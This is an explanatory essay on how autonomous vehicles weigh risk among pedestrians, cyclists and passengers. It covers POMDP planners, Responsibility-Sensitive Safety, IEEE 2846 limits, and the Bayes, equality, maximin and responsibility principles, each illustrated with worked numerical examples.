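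Suppose the software estimates a 2 per cent chance that a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out. Suppose also that 90 per cent of people who are about to step out lean forward in the next half second, as do 10 per cent of those who are only waiting. If she leans forward, the estimate rises to (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 16 per cent. If she doesn't, it falls to about 0.2 per cent.

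### A crossing with a hidden pedestrian

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, applied a POMDP to a harder case, in which the car may be unable to see the pedestrian. A large stationary vehicle blocks the AV's lane just before a crossing and may hide somebody on it. The AV has to steer around the vehicle. In Thornton's simulation, a separate controller steered the AV, and the POMDP set only the speed.

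The model's state consists of the car's speed, its distance along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. An action is a percentage of the desired speed, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. For observations, the software divides the road ahead into small squares and counts those hidden from the lidar. A separate program reports whether it has detected a pedestrian. The car earns 100 points for reaching the end of the path. It loses 50 for failing to yield to someone on the crossing, and 5 for going faster than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing.

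Those three numbers encode most of the ethics of the design. The penalty for failing to yield is ten times the penalty for hurrying past a blind spot, and half the reward for completing the trip. Thornton chose the numbers to get sensible driving, and different ones would have made the car's driving more or less cautious.

Thornton compared the POMDP with two other controllers. The "oracle" had perfect information about the pedestrian's position and gave way to her. The other followed a simple rule, slowing in proportion to the number of squares out of sight. With the pedestrian hidden, the simple-rule car slowed down to pass the obstruction, sped up again and narrowly missed her. The POMDP car did not endanger her, but it slowed to about 2 metres per second and came too close to the stationary vehicle to steer around it. Its steering controller planned less far ahead at low speed and could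 no longer find a path. Thornton judged the POMDP car too conservative. With the pedestrian in plain view, it barely got past the obstruction before stopping for her, and the simple rule did better.

These were single simulated runs of a first design, so they are weak evidence about POMDPs in general. Part of the trouble may come from QMDP, the shortcut Thornton used to solve the problem, which plans as if all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. Thornton thought it suitable because the car's actions do not gather information, but edging forward past a parked van does reveal more of the crossing. QMDP gives the car no reason to move for a better view, because it assumes the uncertainty will disappear anyway. Roff points out that solving POMDPs exactly is often too slow and that approximations do not guarantee the best action.

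In a companion project, *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and colleagues turned the values people use to judge human drivers (safety, legality and mobility) into engineering requirements. They ran the resulting speed controller on a real car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes a second round of design, also with road tests.

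*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) compares a later version of Thornton's POMDP with the paper's own, much simpler controller at a crossing without lights. The simpler controller has four modes: drive normally, yield gently, brake hard, and speed up to clear the crossing when it is too late to stop. In 750 simulated crossings with each method, both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. The POMDP also slowed down for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass, because they might still step out. The four-mode controller kept its speed until the pedestrian moved, which was one of its design requirements, meant to keep traffic flowing.

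That comparison somewhat favours the simpler controller. The POMDP has a variable for the pedestrian's posture (distracted, walking or stopped), but Kapania and colleagues fixed it at "stopped", which removed one of the clues the planner could have used to predict who was about to cross. The simulated cars also drove no faster than 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h). At that speed a car can wait for the pedestrian to move before braking, since even gentle braking stops it in about five metres.

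### What half a second of watching is worth

At ordinary town speeds, waiting for more evidence adds risk. Suppose the pedestrian with a 2 per cent chance of stepping out would suffer a harm of 0.5 if the car hit her at its present speed. If the car carries on, her risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If it brakes hard at once, it will not hit her, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the car behind will run into it and do the passenger a harm of 0.05, a risk of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Braking is the better choice because it carries a quarter of the risk, even though the pedestrian would stay put 98 times in 100.

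The car could instead slow slightly, watch her for half a second, and brake hard only if she leans forward. If slowing slightly brings a 0.5 per cent chance of the same rear-end collision, the risk is 0.00025. With the rates above, she leans forward in 11.6 per cent of cases, and braking hard in those cases adds about 0.0003 to the passenger's risk. In 0.2 per cent of cases, she steps out without leaning forward first. If the car then hits her, with a harm of 0.5, her risk is 0.001.

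| Choice | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brake hard at once | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Slow slightly, watch, then decide | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |

Watching cuts the total risk by more than a third compared with braking at once, and the car brakes hard about one time in nine instead of every time. However, only the passenger benefits, while the pedestrian's chance of being hit rises from zero to one in 500. A planner that minimises total risk would choose to watch even if nobody had decided that shifting risk to the pedestrian was fair.

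The figures also depend on the car being able to stop after the half second. At 36 km/h, with a response time of a tenth of a second and braking of 8 m/s², it stops in about 7 metres if it brakes at once. If it holds its speed for half a second first, it needs 12.25 metres, and if it slows at 2 m/s² while watching, it needs about 10.7. With the pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the car can therefore wait and still stop in time only if it slows while watching. At 10 metres, it cannot stop in time even if it slows. If the late stop ended in an impact with a harm of 0.1, watching would have a total risk of about 0.0033, and braking at once would be better.

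Slowing down may also change what the pedestrian does. Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, in *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, treat intention as a hidden variable that a vehicle and a pedestrian communicate to each other through their movements. A pedestrian may read a slight slowing as an invitation to cross. In the example, if slowing slightly raised her chance of stepping out from 2 per cent to more than about 4 per cent, the car would do better to brake properly.

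Some evidence suggests that inferring hidden states also helps in heavier traffic. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulated an AV that had to make three lane changes in quick succession on a motorway. A POMDP planner that inferred other drivers' internal states outperformed both an over-confident planner and a conservative one. It did as well as or better than QMDP, which does not plan for what the car will learn later.

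### The robot that could not find a way through

All these calculations average over the possible futures, and an average can hide a small chance of something terrible. A planner could instead guard against the worst case by moving only if no action by any road user could lead to a collision. This rule only slows the car when there is one pedestrian on an empty street, but it can stop the car altogether in a crowd.

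*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better prediction of each person's path is not enough to solve this. Even with exact predictions of everyone's path, a robot would find no gap in a row of people walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, although they would readily make one. The planner also needs a model of cooperation, in which people's paths depend on the robot's.

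Trautman tested this with a robot in a busy university cafeteria, over 488 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. Excessive caution could also be unsafe. In one run, a robot drove into a wall while trying to make way for people.

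The lesson carries over to cars only in part. A cafeteria robot moves slowly among people who can see it, and a diner who fails to step aside may get a bump. A car that relies on people to make room endangers anyone who has not noticed it. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a driver who can swerve into the other lane to spare a dog, but who will avoid a crash only if an oncoming driver makes room. However, Camara and Fox report that most current AVs always stop for pedestrians or drive around them, which may bring the cars to a standstill once people learn to take advantage of it.

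### A safe distance and the assumptions behind it

A third policy, between averaging and preparing for everything, is to guard fully against reasonable behaviour and not at all against the rest. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car with traffic on every side cannot guarantee that none of the others will hit it, and that it can avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident. They base this standard on the legal duty of care, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others.

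RSS turns a few common-sense rules into mathematics. The simplest is not to hit anyone from behind. Let the rear car drive at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case that the model allows, the front car suddenly brakes at a_max. The rear car speeds up at a_acc for a response time ρ and then brakes at no less than a_min. The smallest safe gap between them is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

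or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the front car stops.

Suppose both cars are driving at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2 m/s² and a_min = 5 m/s². The gap must be about 17 metres if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and nearly 20 metres if it may brake at up to 10 m/s². If there were no limit on its braking, the rear car would have to treat it as a stationary object and keep 29 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this assumption would not allow traffic to flow normally.

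A car that starts at a safe distance, and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes unsafe, will never run into the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction, from one safe moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions along the direction of the road. Both proofs depend on the limits, so the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than a_max. The driver behind can't know how hard the car ahead is able to brake.

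RSS also gives an answer to trolley cases. A car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another one, regardless of the number of victims. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* even lets an AV break lane-marking rules to swerve around a sudden obstacle, provided that the swerve causes no other collision. In Nyholm and Smids's truck case, the car may therefore not swerve into the man on the pavement, even to save its five passengers, because that would cause a new accident.

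RSS also changes the choice between hard braking and watching. Under RSS, the driver behind must leave enough room for a reasonable emergency stop, so the AV need not weigh the 5 per cent chance of a rear-end collision. The risk to the passenger's neck is the same with or without this rule, but RSS makes the driver behind responsible for preventing the injury.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes related work by Althoff and others that takes the same approach more openly. Their software calculates every place that other road users could reach, but excludes behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for an accident. This is reasonable between two adult drivers, but much harder to defend when the other person is a six-year-old chasing a ball, who cannot be held to a traffic rule like an adult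 even if they may have broken it. RSS has a separate rule about taking care where visibility is poor, and how far it protects the child depends on the model's assumptions about how fast and how suddenly a child can appear.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such limits, because the limits determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

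### How fast can a pedestrian be expected to move?

IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in April 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider in models of safe driving. An overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". One example in the overview is whether a driver should expect a pedestrian on the pavement to jump sideways into the road at any moment.

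For several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. When somebody is crossing the road, these include the person's speed, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to respond. The limits appear in the overview as symbols, such as v ≤ v_max, and a review of 30 technical documents offers figures that could replace them. The fastest walker in one laboratory study reached 1.8 metres per second. A study of jaywalkers recorded a maximum of 4.6, and another source gives 12.4 metres per second, about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters.

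The choice among these figures effectively limits the car's speed. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres to the side of the AV's path, and the AV must be able to stop before she could reach that path. With braking of 8 m/s² and a response time of 0.1 seconds, the results are as follows.

| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | Time she needs to reach the AV's path | Highest safe speed for the AV |
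|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | 1.7 s | 45 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s | 0.65 s | 16 km/h |
| 12.4 m/s | 0.24 s | 4 km/h |

Few cities would accept cars that drive at 16 km/h past everyone on the pavement, yet people do sometimes run into the road at 4.6 metres per second. If the car assumes that pedestrians move no faster than 1.8 metres per second, it puts someone who runs at greater risk. If it assumes 4.6, it delays its passengers and everyone behind them. A figure in between only changes how many people move faster than the car assumes. The lower limit could still be the right choice, since small delays to very many people add up, but the person who runs has not agreed to this trade-off and may be too young to understand it.

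The standard also excludes a large part of the problem, errors in perception and prediction, and a 2025 amendment keeps that exclusion, according to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. A car can therefore respect every assumption about how pedestrians move and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. IEEE 3321-2024, a later guide, covers how developers can find and check values for the limits.

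### People whose movements the software predicts badly

Prediction errors put some road users at more risk than others. In the braking example, hard braking imposes a risk of 0.0025 on the passenger, so it is better than carrying on once the chance that the pedestrian steps out is above 0.5 per cent (0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025). Suppose the true chance for a child at the kerb is 2 per cent, but the software has learned mainly from adults and estimates 0.4 per cent. A planner choosing between those two options then carries on, which exposes the child to a risk of 0.01, four times what braking would have imposed on the passenger. The underestimate has the same effect as counting harm to children at a fifth of its proper weight, even though nobody chose to do so.

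Wheelchair users may face a different error. Kapania and colleagues varied when their simulated pedestrian stepped out, but the pedestrian always crossed at 1.2 metres per second. Crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide takes about 2.9 seconds at that speed and 4.4 seconds at 0.8 metres per second. A car that plans to arrive just as the typical pedestrian leaves the lane would be due to arrive while a slower person was still in it. The car would normally detect the person and brake, but with less room, and wheelchair users would have cars bearing down on them more often than other people do.

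Some common methods make it hard to measure how much worse predictions are for such groups. IEEE's overview puts all pedestrians in one category, and its literature review gives figures for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles but notes a gap for other vulnerable road users. Li and Okhrin trained an ethical planner on recorded traffic and used a neural network to predict where other vehicles would go. For pedestrians and cyclists, they instead added random noise to the paths these people actually followed. The planner therefore had roughly correct predictions for the people whom a real system may predict worst, so good results in this test cannot show how it would treat someone who moved unexpectedly.

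Developers could have the software consider a wider range of possible movements for anyone whose behavior is hard to predict. The car would then slow down more for a child or a wheelchair user than for an adult on foot. This would protect them but add some delay. The car would not leave the extra room, however, if the software gave a wrong prediction high confidence instead of detecting that it was poor. Considering a wide range of movements can also leave the car stuck, as happened in Thornton's simulation.

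### Uncertain facts and uncertain morals

Better sensors and more data would reduce many of these errors, but a developer would still have to decide whether the passenger's gain justifies the pedestrian's extra risk of 0.001. A developer who knows every probability may still not know which moral view is correct. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim have written about this second kind of uncertainty, moral uncertainty, in the programming of AVs.

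One response is to act on the moral view that seems most likely to be true. Another is to treat moral views rather like possible states of the world, scoring each action under every view and weighting the scores by one's confidence in each view. These methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer is 60 per cent confident that all harm counts equally, and 40 per cent confident that harm to a pedestrian counts five times as much as harm to a passenger, who chose to travel by car. Lower scores are better. On the first view, slowing slightly and watching scores about 0.0015, and braking at once scores 0.0025. On the second, watching scores about 0.0055 and braking still scores 0.0025. A car that acts on the more likely view should therefore watch. If it weighs both views, watching scores 0.6 × 0.0015 + 0.4 × 0.0055, or about 0.0031, so it should brake at once.

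The calculation resembles the one for the pedestrian's intentions, but its inputs are much less reliable. Two moral views may not share a scale on which one can be "five times" as strict as the other, and some views forbid certain trades outright. Moral uncertainty also doesn't shrink as the car drives. If the pedestrian leans forward, the software can update its prediction of what she will do, but it gets no new information about how much her safety should count. A developer has to choose a weight before the trip, and the car then applies it as if it were certainly correct. Roff doubts that public opinion research can supply the answer, because experiments with moral dilemmas reveal what people think, which may differ from what morality requires.

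## What is a fair way to divide risk among road users?

To decide in advance how much weight to give a pedestrian's safety relative to a passenger's, a developer needs some view of how to divide risk fairly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines five principles, written as formulas for a research planner. The car should keep total risk low, spread risk evenly, protect the worst-off, give less weight to people who caused the danger, and stay below a maximum level of risk whenever it can.

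All but one of the formulas use Rᵢ, the risk that a trajectory imposes on road user i. The chance of a collision changes along the trajectory, and the chances at different moments are not independent, so adding them up would count the same collision several times. Geisslinger and colleagues instead set Rᵢ to the highest value of probability times harm at any point on the trajectory.

### Two ways past a cyclist

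Suppose the AV in the earlier street scene passes the cyclist. In option 1, it stays in its lane and passes close to her. In option 2, it crosses the centre line, which gives her more room but brings the AV closer to an oncoming car with only a driver inside. The figures below are invented, and the collision probabilities are far higher than would be acceptable on a real road, to keep the arithmetic simple.

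| | Option 1: stay close to the cyclist | Option 2: cross the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.0020 | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 |
| AV passenger's risk | 0 | 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 |
| Total risk | 0.0020 | 0.0029 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Greatest individual risk | 0.0020 | 0.0012 |

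Option 1 has the lower total risk, and the worst harm it could cause is less severe. Option 2 divides the risk more equally, and the highest risk to any one person is lower than under option 1.

The AV could also wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone. This avoids the conflict and delays the AV by a few seconds, so it will often be the best choice. On a long road with steady oncoming traffic, however, waiting could take several minutes and hold up a queue of drivers, and the AV would eventually have to choose how to pass.

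### Least total risk

Geisslinger and colleagues call the first principle the Bayes principle. Its cost is the average risk of the n road users in the scene:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.

The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost. If everybody's safety matters equally, a simple argument for this principle is that less total risk means less injury over many journeys. Dividing by n doesn't change which option has the lower cost when the same people are present under both. Here the costs are about 0.0007 for option 1 and 0.0010 for option 2.

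Like the earlier totals, this average ignores who bears the risk. Its value for option 1 would be the same if three people shared the risk that the cyclist bears alone. It also allows small harms to many people to outweigh a grave harm to one. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen (2020) imagines a driver who must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or setting off a rock slide that will crush a thousand parked cars but injure nobody. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide.

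Geisslinger and colleagues avoid that case by leaving out property damage, but bruises add up in the same way. Suppose an autonomous bus with 60 passengers could brake hard for a pedestrian. Braking hard would give each passenger a 10 per cent chance of a bruise with a harm of 0.01, so their risks would add up to 0.06. Otherwise, the pedestrian would have a 10 per cent chance of an injury with a harm of 0.5, which is a risk of 0.05. A bus that minimised total risk would therefore not brake hard.

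Kauppinen's remedy, which draws on work by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, is to count a harm only if it gives somebody a claim strong enough to compete with the other claims at stake. A bruise is too minor to compete with a broken leg, so the bus should brake. Kauppinen leaves open which injuries are serious enough to compete.

### Equal risk

The equality principle measures how far people's risks lie apart. Its cost is the average difference over all pairs of road users:

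J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2), with each pair counted once.

Geisslinger and colleagues added this term to keep the planner from achieving a low total by placing an exceptionally high risk on one person. In the example, it favours option 2 by a wide margin.

Used alone, the formula would also favor making some people worse off without benefiting anyone. A trajectory that exposed all three people to a risk of 0.0020 would have a perfect score of zero, although it would be worse than option 1 for two of them and better for nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Berkey avoids it in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* by arguing that firms should first reduce deaths and injuries as much as possible, and only then spread the remaining risk evenly.

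The result also depends on who is included in the comparison. Suppose the AV's sensors detect seven people on the pavement who are in no danger under either option. The average difference is then 0.00040 for option 1 and 0.00048 for option 2, so option 1 becomes the more equal choice. Three such bystanders are enough to reverse the order. The cyclist's risk is still high and has not changed, but it is now compared with many risks of zero, and option 2 would raise two more people above zero. A developer who uses this formula therefore has to decide whether to compare everyone in view or only the people the manoeuvre endangers.

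### Protecting the worst-off

The political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would hold. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. This policy is called maximin because it maximises the minimum.

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Leben applied maximin to each person's chance of surviving a crash. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with four pedestrians and one passenger. If the car slows down but stays on course, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving, while the passenger has a 99 per cent chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 per cent chance and each pedestrian has a 99 per cent chance. Maximin selects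 the option with the higher minimum chance of survival, so the car stays on course.

On these figures, about 3.8 people would be expected to die if the car stays on course and about 1.0 if it swerves. The car stays on course because the highest risk to any one person is then four percentage points lower than if it swerves. If those two highest risks were swapped, the car would swerve.

Leben replies that the result may seem less strange to people who really imagine not knowing which of the five they will be, and that any moral rule, followed consistently, sometimes gives results that people find wrong. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben also argues that engineers should work directly on the problem of cooperation rather than try to imitate human moral instincts, which evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate.

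The appeal to the veil of ignorance can be tested by calculation. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car stayed on course and a 79 per cent chance if it swerved. A self-interested person who wanted to live would choose the swerve.

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Keeling rejects Leben's algorithm. Rawls's parties divide "primary goods", which everybody wants whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is. If it is not, Leben's parties are choosing between gambles, and the usual standards for rational gambling apply.

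Keeling argues against maximin using one of those standards, the Archimedean property. If outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C, the property requires that a gamble between A and C be better than a certainty of B when the chance of C is small enough. Most people's behaviour fits this. They will cross a quiet road to collect some money, despite a tiny chance of death. Someone following maximin would not cross, because they would judge every gamble by its worst outcome.

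The car's choice can also depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. Suppose the car must either hit four pedestrians or swerve and hit one, and that everyone it hits will certainly die and everyone else will certainly live. The lowest probability of survival is then zero for both actions. A strict method then compares the second-worst-off person under each action. That person dies if the car hits the four pedestrians and lives if it swerves, so the car swerves. Keeling notes that this method always saves the larger group when the outcomes are certain. The version that Philosophical Disquisitions describes removes the tied values and then compares the lowest that remain. If it removes every zero at once, only survivors remain under both actions, and the car picks at random between killing one person and killing four.

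An algorithm that favours whoever is least likely to survive also gives people a small reason not to protect themselves, though few would stop wearing a helmet because of such a rare event. And as *Towards Just AI Systems* argues, a system that protects the worst-off within its own decisions does not guarantee that the worst-off in society do better overall. The person least likely to survive a crash may, for example, be the richest person in the street.

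Geisslinger and colleagues use a different measure of who is worst off. Their cost is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1:

J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ.

This formula does not include probability. In the cyclist example, option 1 is better because a harm of 0.5 is less than one of 0.6, even though the cyclist's risk under option 1 is higher than anyone's under option 2. If "worst-off" means the person at greatest risk, option 2 is better. Using harm alone gives weight to severe injuries that would otherwise count for little because they are improbable. But it also makes a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.6 count as worse than a near-certain harm of 0.5, which is hard to defend because unlikely disasters are possible on every trip.

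### Less weight for those who caused the danger

Kauppinen describes three students who race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop. She can hit the students or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even though only one person would then be at risk, because the students created the danger by their own choice and it would be unfair to make Sven suffer for it.

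This argument draws on the ethics of self-defence, particularly the work of the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A person who is "liable" to a harm has lost the right not to suffer it, but need not deserve it or be a bad person. McMahan's most disputed example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks even this driver is liable, having chosen an activity that can endanger others, but the liability is so slight that it would be best for the two to share the harm if they could. Kauppinen concludes that choosing to ride in an AV usually makes a person slightly liable as well, so the car should by default shift risk from bystanders to its users.

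Geisslinger and colleagues give each road user a responsibility score rᵢ, from 0 up to but not including 1, and calculate

J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ.

The planner subtracts J_R from the total-risk cost, J_B, so that the risk of a responsible person counts for less. The subtraction is meant never to give the car a reason to endanger someone for its own sake. This requires dividing J_R by n, as J_B is, but the printed formula omits that division. Without it, with three road users and a responsibility score of 0.5, the person's risk would have a negative weight, 1/3 − 0.5, so increasing that risk would lower this part of the cost. With the division, the weight is (1 − rᵢ)/n, which is always above zero.

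The score can reflect whether a road user has broken a traffic rule, which the software checks by calculating where that person could legally have gone. It can also reflect the danger that heavy, fast vehicles create, so everyone in a motor vehicle gets a small score however well they drive. Finally, it can reflect who had room to avoid the collision, which in a rear-end crash is usually the driver behind.

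A small score would not change the result for the cyclist. If the risks to the oncoming driver and the AV's passenger were discounted equally, option 2 would have the lower total only if the discount exceeded 37.5 per cent. If only the passenger's risk were discounted, the discount would have to exceed 75 per cent. Kauppinen's default doesn't settle this case either, because option 2 puts as much risk on the oncoming driver, an outsider, as on the AV's own user.

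The main difficulty is that a car may not know why people are in the road. Ricky can guess what the students are doing from their appearance and the time of year, but a car may detect only that three people are where no pedestrian should be. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The software could not distinguish this pedestrian from a careless one. Kauppinen accepts that if cars cannot take such facts into account, that is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to restrict their use. A more modest response is to use low scores and give none to anyone who might be a child.

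### A ceiling on acceptable risk

The fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The planner rejects any trajectory whose risk exceeds R_max as long as one within the limit is available. In the example, an R_max of 0.0015 would rule out option 1 and allow option 2, while an R_max of 0.0010 would rule out both and make the AV wait. If every trajectory exceeds R_max, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and picks the one with the lowest risk cost.

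A limit on the risk to any one person protects individuals in a way that adding up harms and benefits across everyone cannot. If the car could wait, it may not expose a cyclist to more than the maximum risk to save passengers time, however many of them are in a hurry. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and safe-distance rules already reflect a similar judgement about acceptable risk, without putting a number on it.

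Any risk ceiling above zero allows the car to impose some risk on people who have not agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that imposing a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* counts Hansson among several philosophers who treat driving as a clear case of acceptable risk, and adds that most people would sooner give up a theory of risk than accept that driving is wrong. Hansson's condition is still hard for AVs to meet. A cyclist who never travels by car benefits less from the system than a driver does, perhaps only through deliveries and ambulances, so an equal ceiling for both may not be fair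 to her.

The main problem is choosing a value for the ceiling, and Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose one. They suggest that the present risk from human drivers gives a first indication, but expect the public to demand that AVs be much safer. The ceiling also applies to one manoeuvre at a time, so it limits the risk a single car may impose on the cyclist but not her total risk from fifty cars in a row.

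### Can the principles be added together?

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, and they combine the four that measure cost in a weighted sum:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

Each w is a weight. Their preprint repeats J_B in the last position, but its explanation requires J_R there, because otherwise the total-risk term would cancel itself out.

The terms are on very different scales. Suppose all weights are 1, nobody is responsible and γ is 1. In the cyclist example, total risk and equality together add about 0.0020 to the cost of option 1 and 0.0014 to the cost of option 2. The worst-harm term adds 0.5 to the first and 0.6 to the second, so it alone determines that the planner chooses option 1. A higher γ shrinks this term. The planner still chooses option 1 at γ = 14 but switches to option 2 at γ = 15. Equal weights therefore do not give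 the principles equal influence, and the value of γ, which looks like a technical detail, can change which people the car endangers.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised this way of using ethical principles. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criticism: some of the principles have been taken out of context, and they may directly oppose each other in certain situations.

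Maximin is a good example of the first complaint. Rawls designed it for choosing the basic rules of a society. Leben applied it to chances of survival in a single crash, and Geisslinger and colleagues applied it to the severity of an injury, ignoring its probability. A developer can't rely on Rawls's authority for either version. In the cyclist example, Geisslinger and colleagues' version gives the opposite result from a rule that protects the person at greatest risk.

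The example also shows that the principles conflict, but that alone is a weaker objection. Careful people also weigh fairness against total harm, and a planner that used only one principle would be worse. Poszler, quoted by Presseportal, says that earlier attempts to rely on traditional ethical theories reached a dead end because in many traffic situations every available action violated some principle. Weighing risks allows more gradual judgements. This is a reasonable defence of trade-offs, but it does not justify any particular weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to social consensus.

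Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that planners measure risk only from the AV's point of view. When an AV overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may calculate with high confidence that there is enough room, while the other driver does not know the AV is there and may steer into it. They also criticize planners for ignoring differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, but this criticism does not apply to Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula, which already assigns more harm to the lighter party.

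### Rules that serve each person in advance

So far the example has treated the cyclist, the driver and the passenger as three separate people, but the same person may be all three over a year. A rule that leaves her worse off when she cycles may protect her when she is in a car.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time, whatever happens later. A traveller who flies because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen well even if the plane crashes. They apply this to a worry raised by the philosopher Patrick Lin. If AVs halved the number of road deaths in the United States, they might save 20,000 people a year but kill 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that this does not sacrifice the 4,000 as long as AVs lowered everybody's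 risk beforehand, as seat belts do. But they add that if AVs raised the risk for an identifiable group, that could be a major ethical problem.

The cyclist example can be tested in this way by imagining a town where every AV passes cyclists in the same manner. A person there is the cyclist in some of these encounters and sits in one of the two cars in the rest. Option 1 gives her the lower overall risk if she is the cyclist in fewer than about 44 per cent of them. Most people in a town full of cars would therefore benefit from option 1, the rule with the lowest total risk. But someone who only cycles would face four times as much risk per encounter under option 1 as under option 2, and she belongs to the kind of identifiable group that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had in mind.

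They also propose that all users of AVs share the cost of crashes, for instance through a tax or compulsory insurance, because every user takes part in an activity that endangers others. This would compensate injured cyclists but would not lower cyclists' risk of injury.

Berkey also judges fairness before any crash happens, when nobody knows who will be in which position. A car that minimises total harm will therefore tend to spread risk evenly among people in vehicles. He makes an exception for pedestrians and cyclists. They expose others to little or no danger, so he finds it plausible that people who choose to travel by car should bear the larger share of the risk. This is a reason to prefer option 2, although its total risk is higher.

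Berkey is mainly concerned with what firms may sell. In one of his cases, a bus carrying 31 people has swerved into the lane of an AV on a cliffside road. If the AV carries on, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back and have a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff, killing everyone in the bus. If the AV drives into the cliff wall instead, its single occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying. A car that always put its occupant first would carry on, and the expected number of deaths would be about 28 instead of about 0.1.

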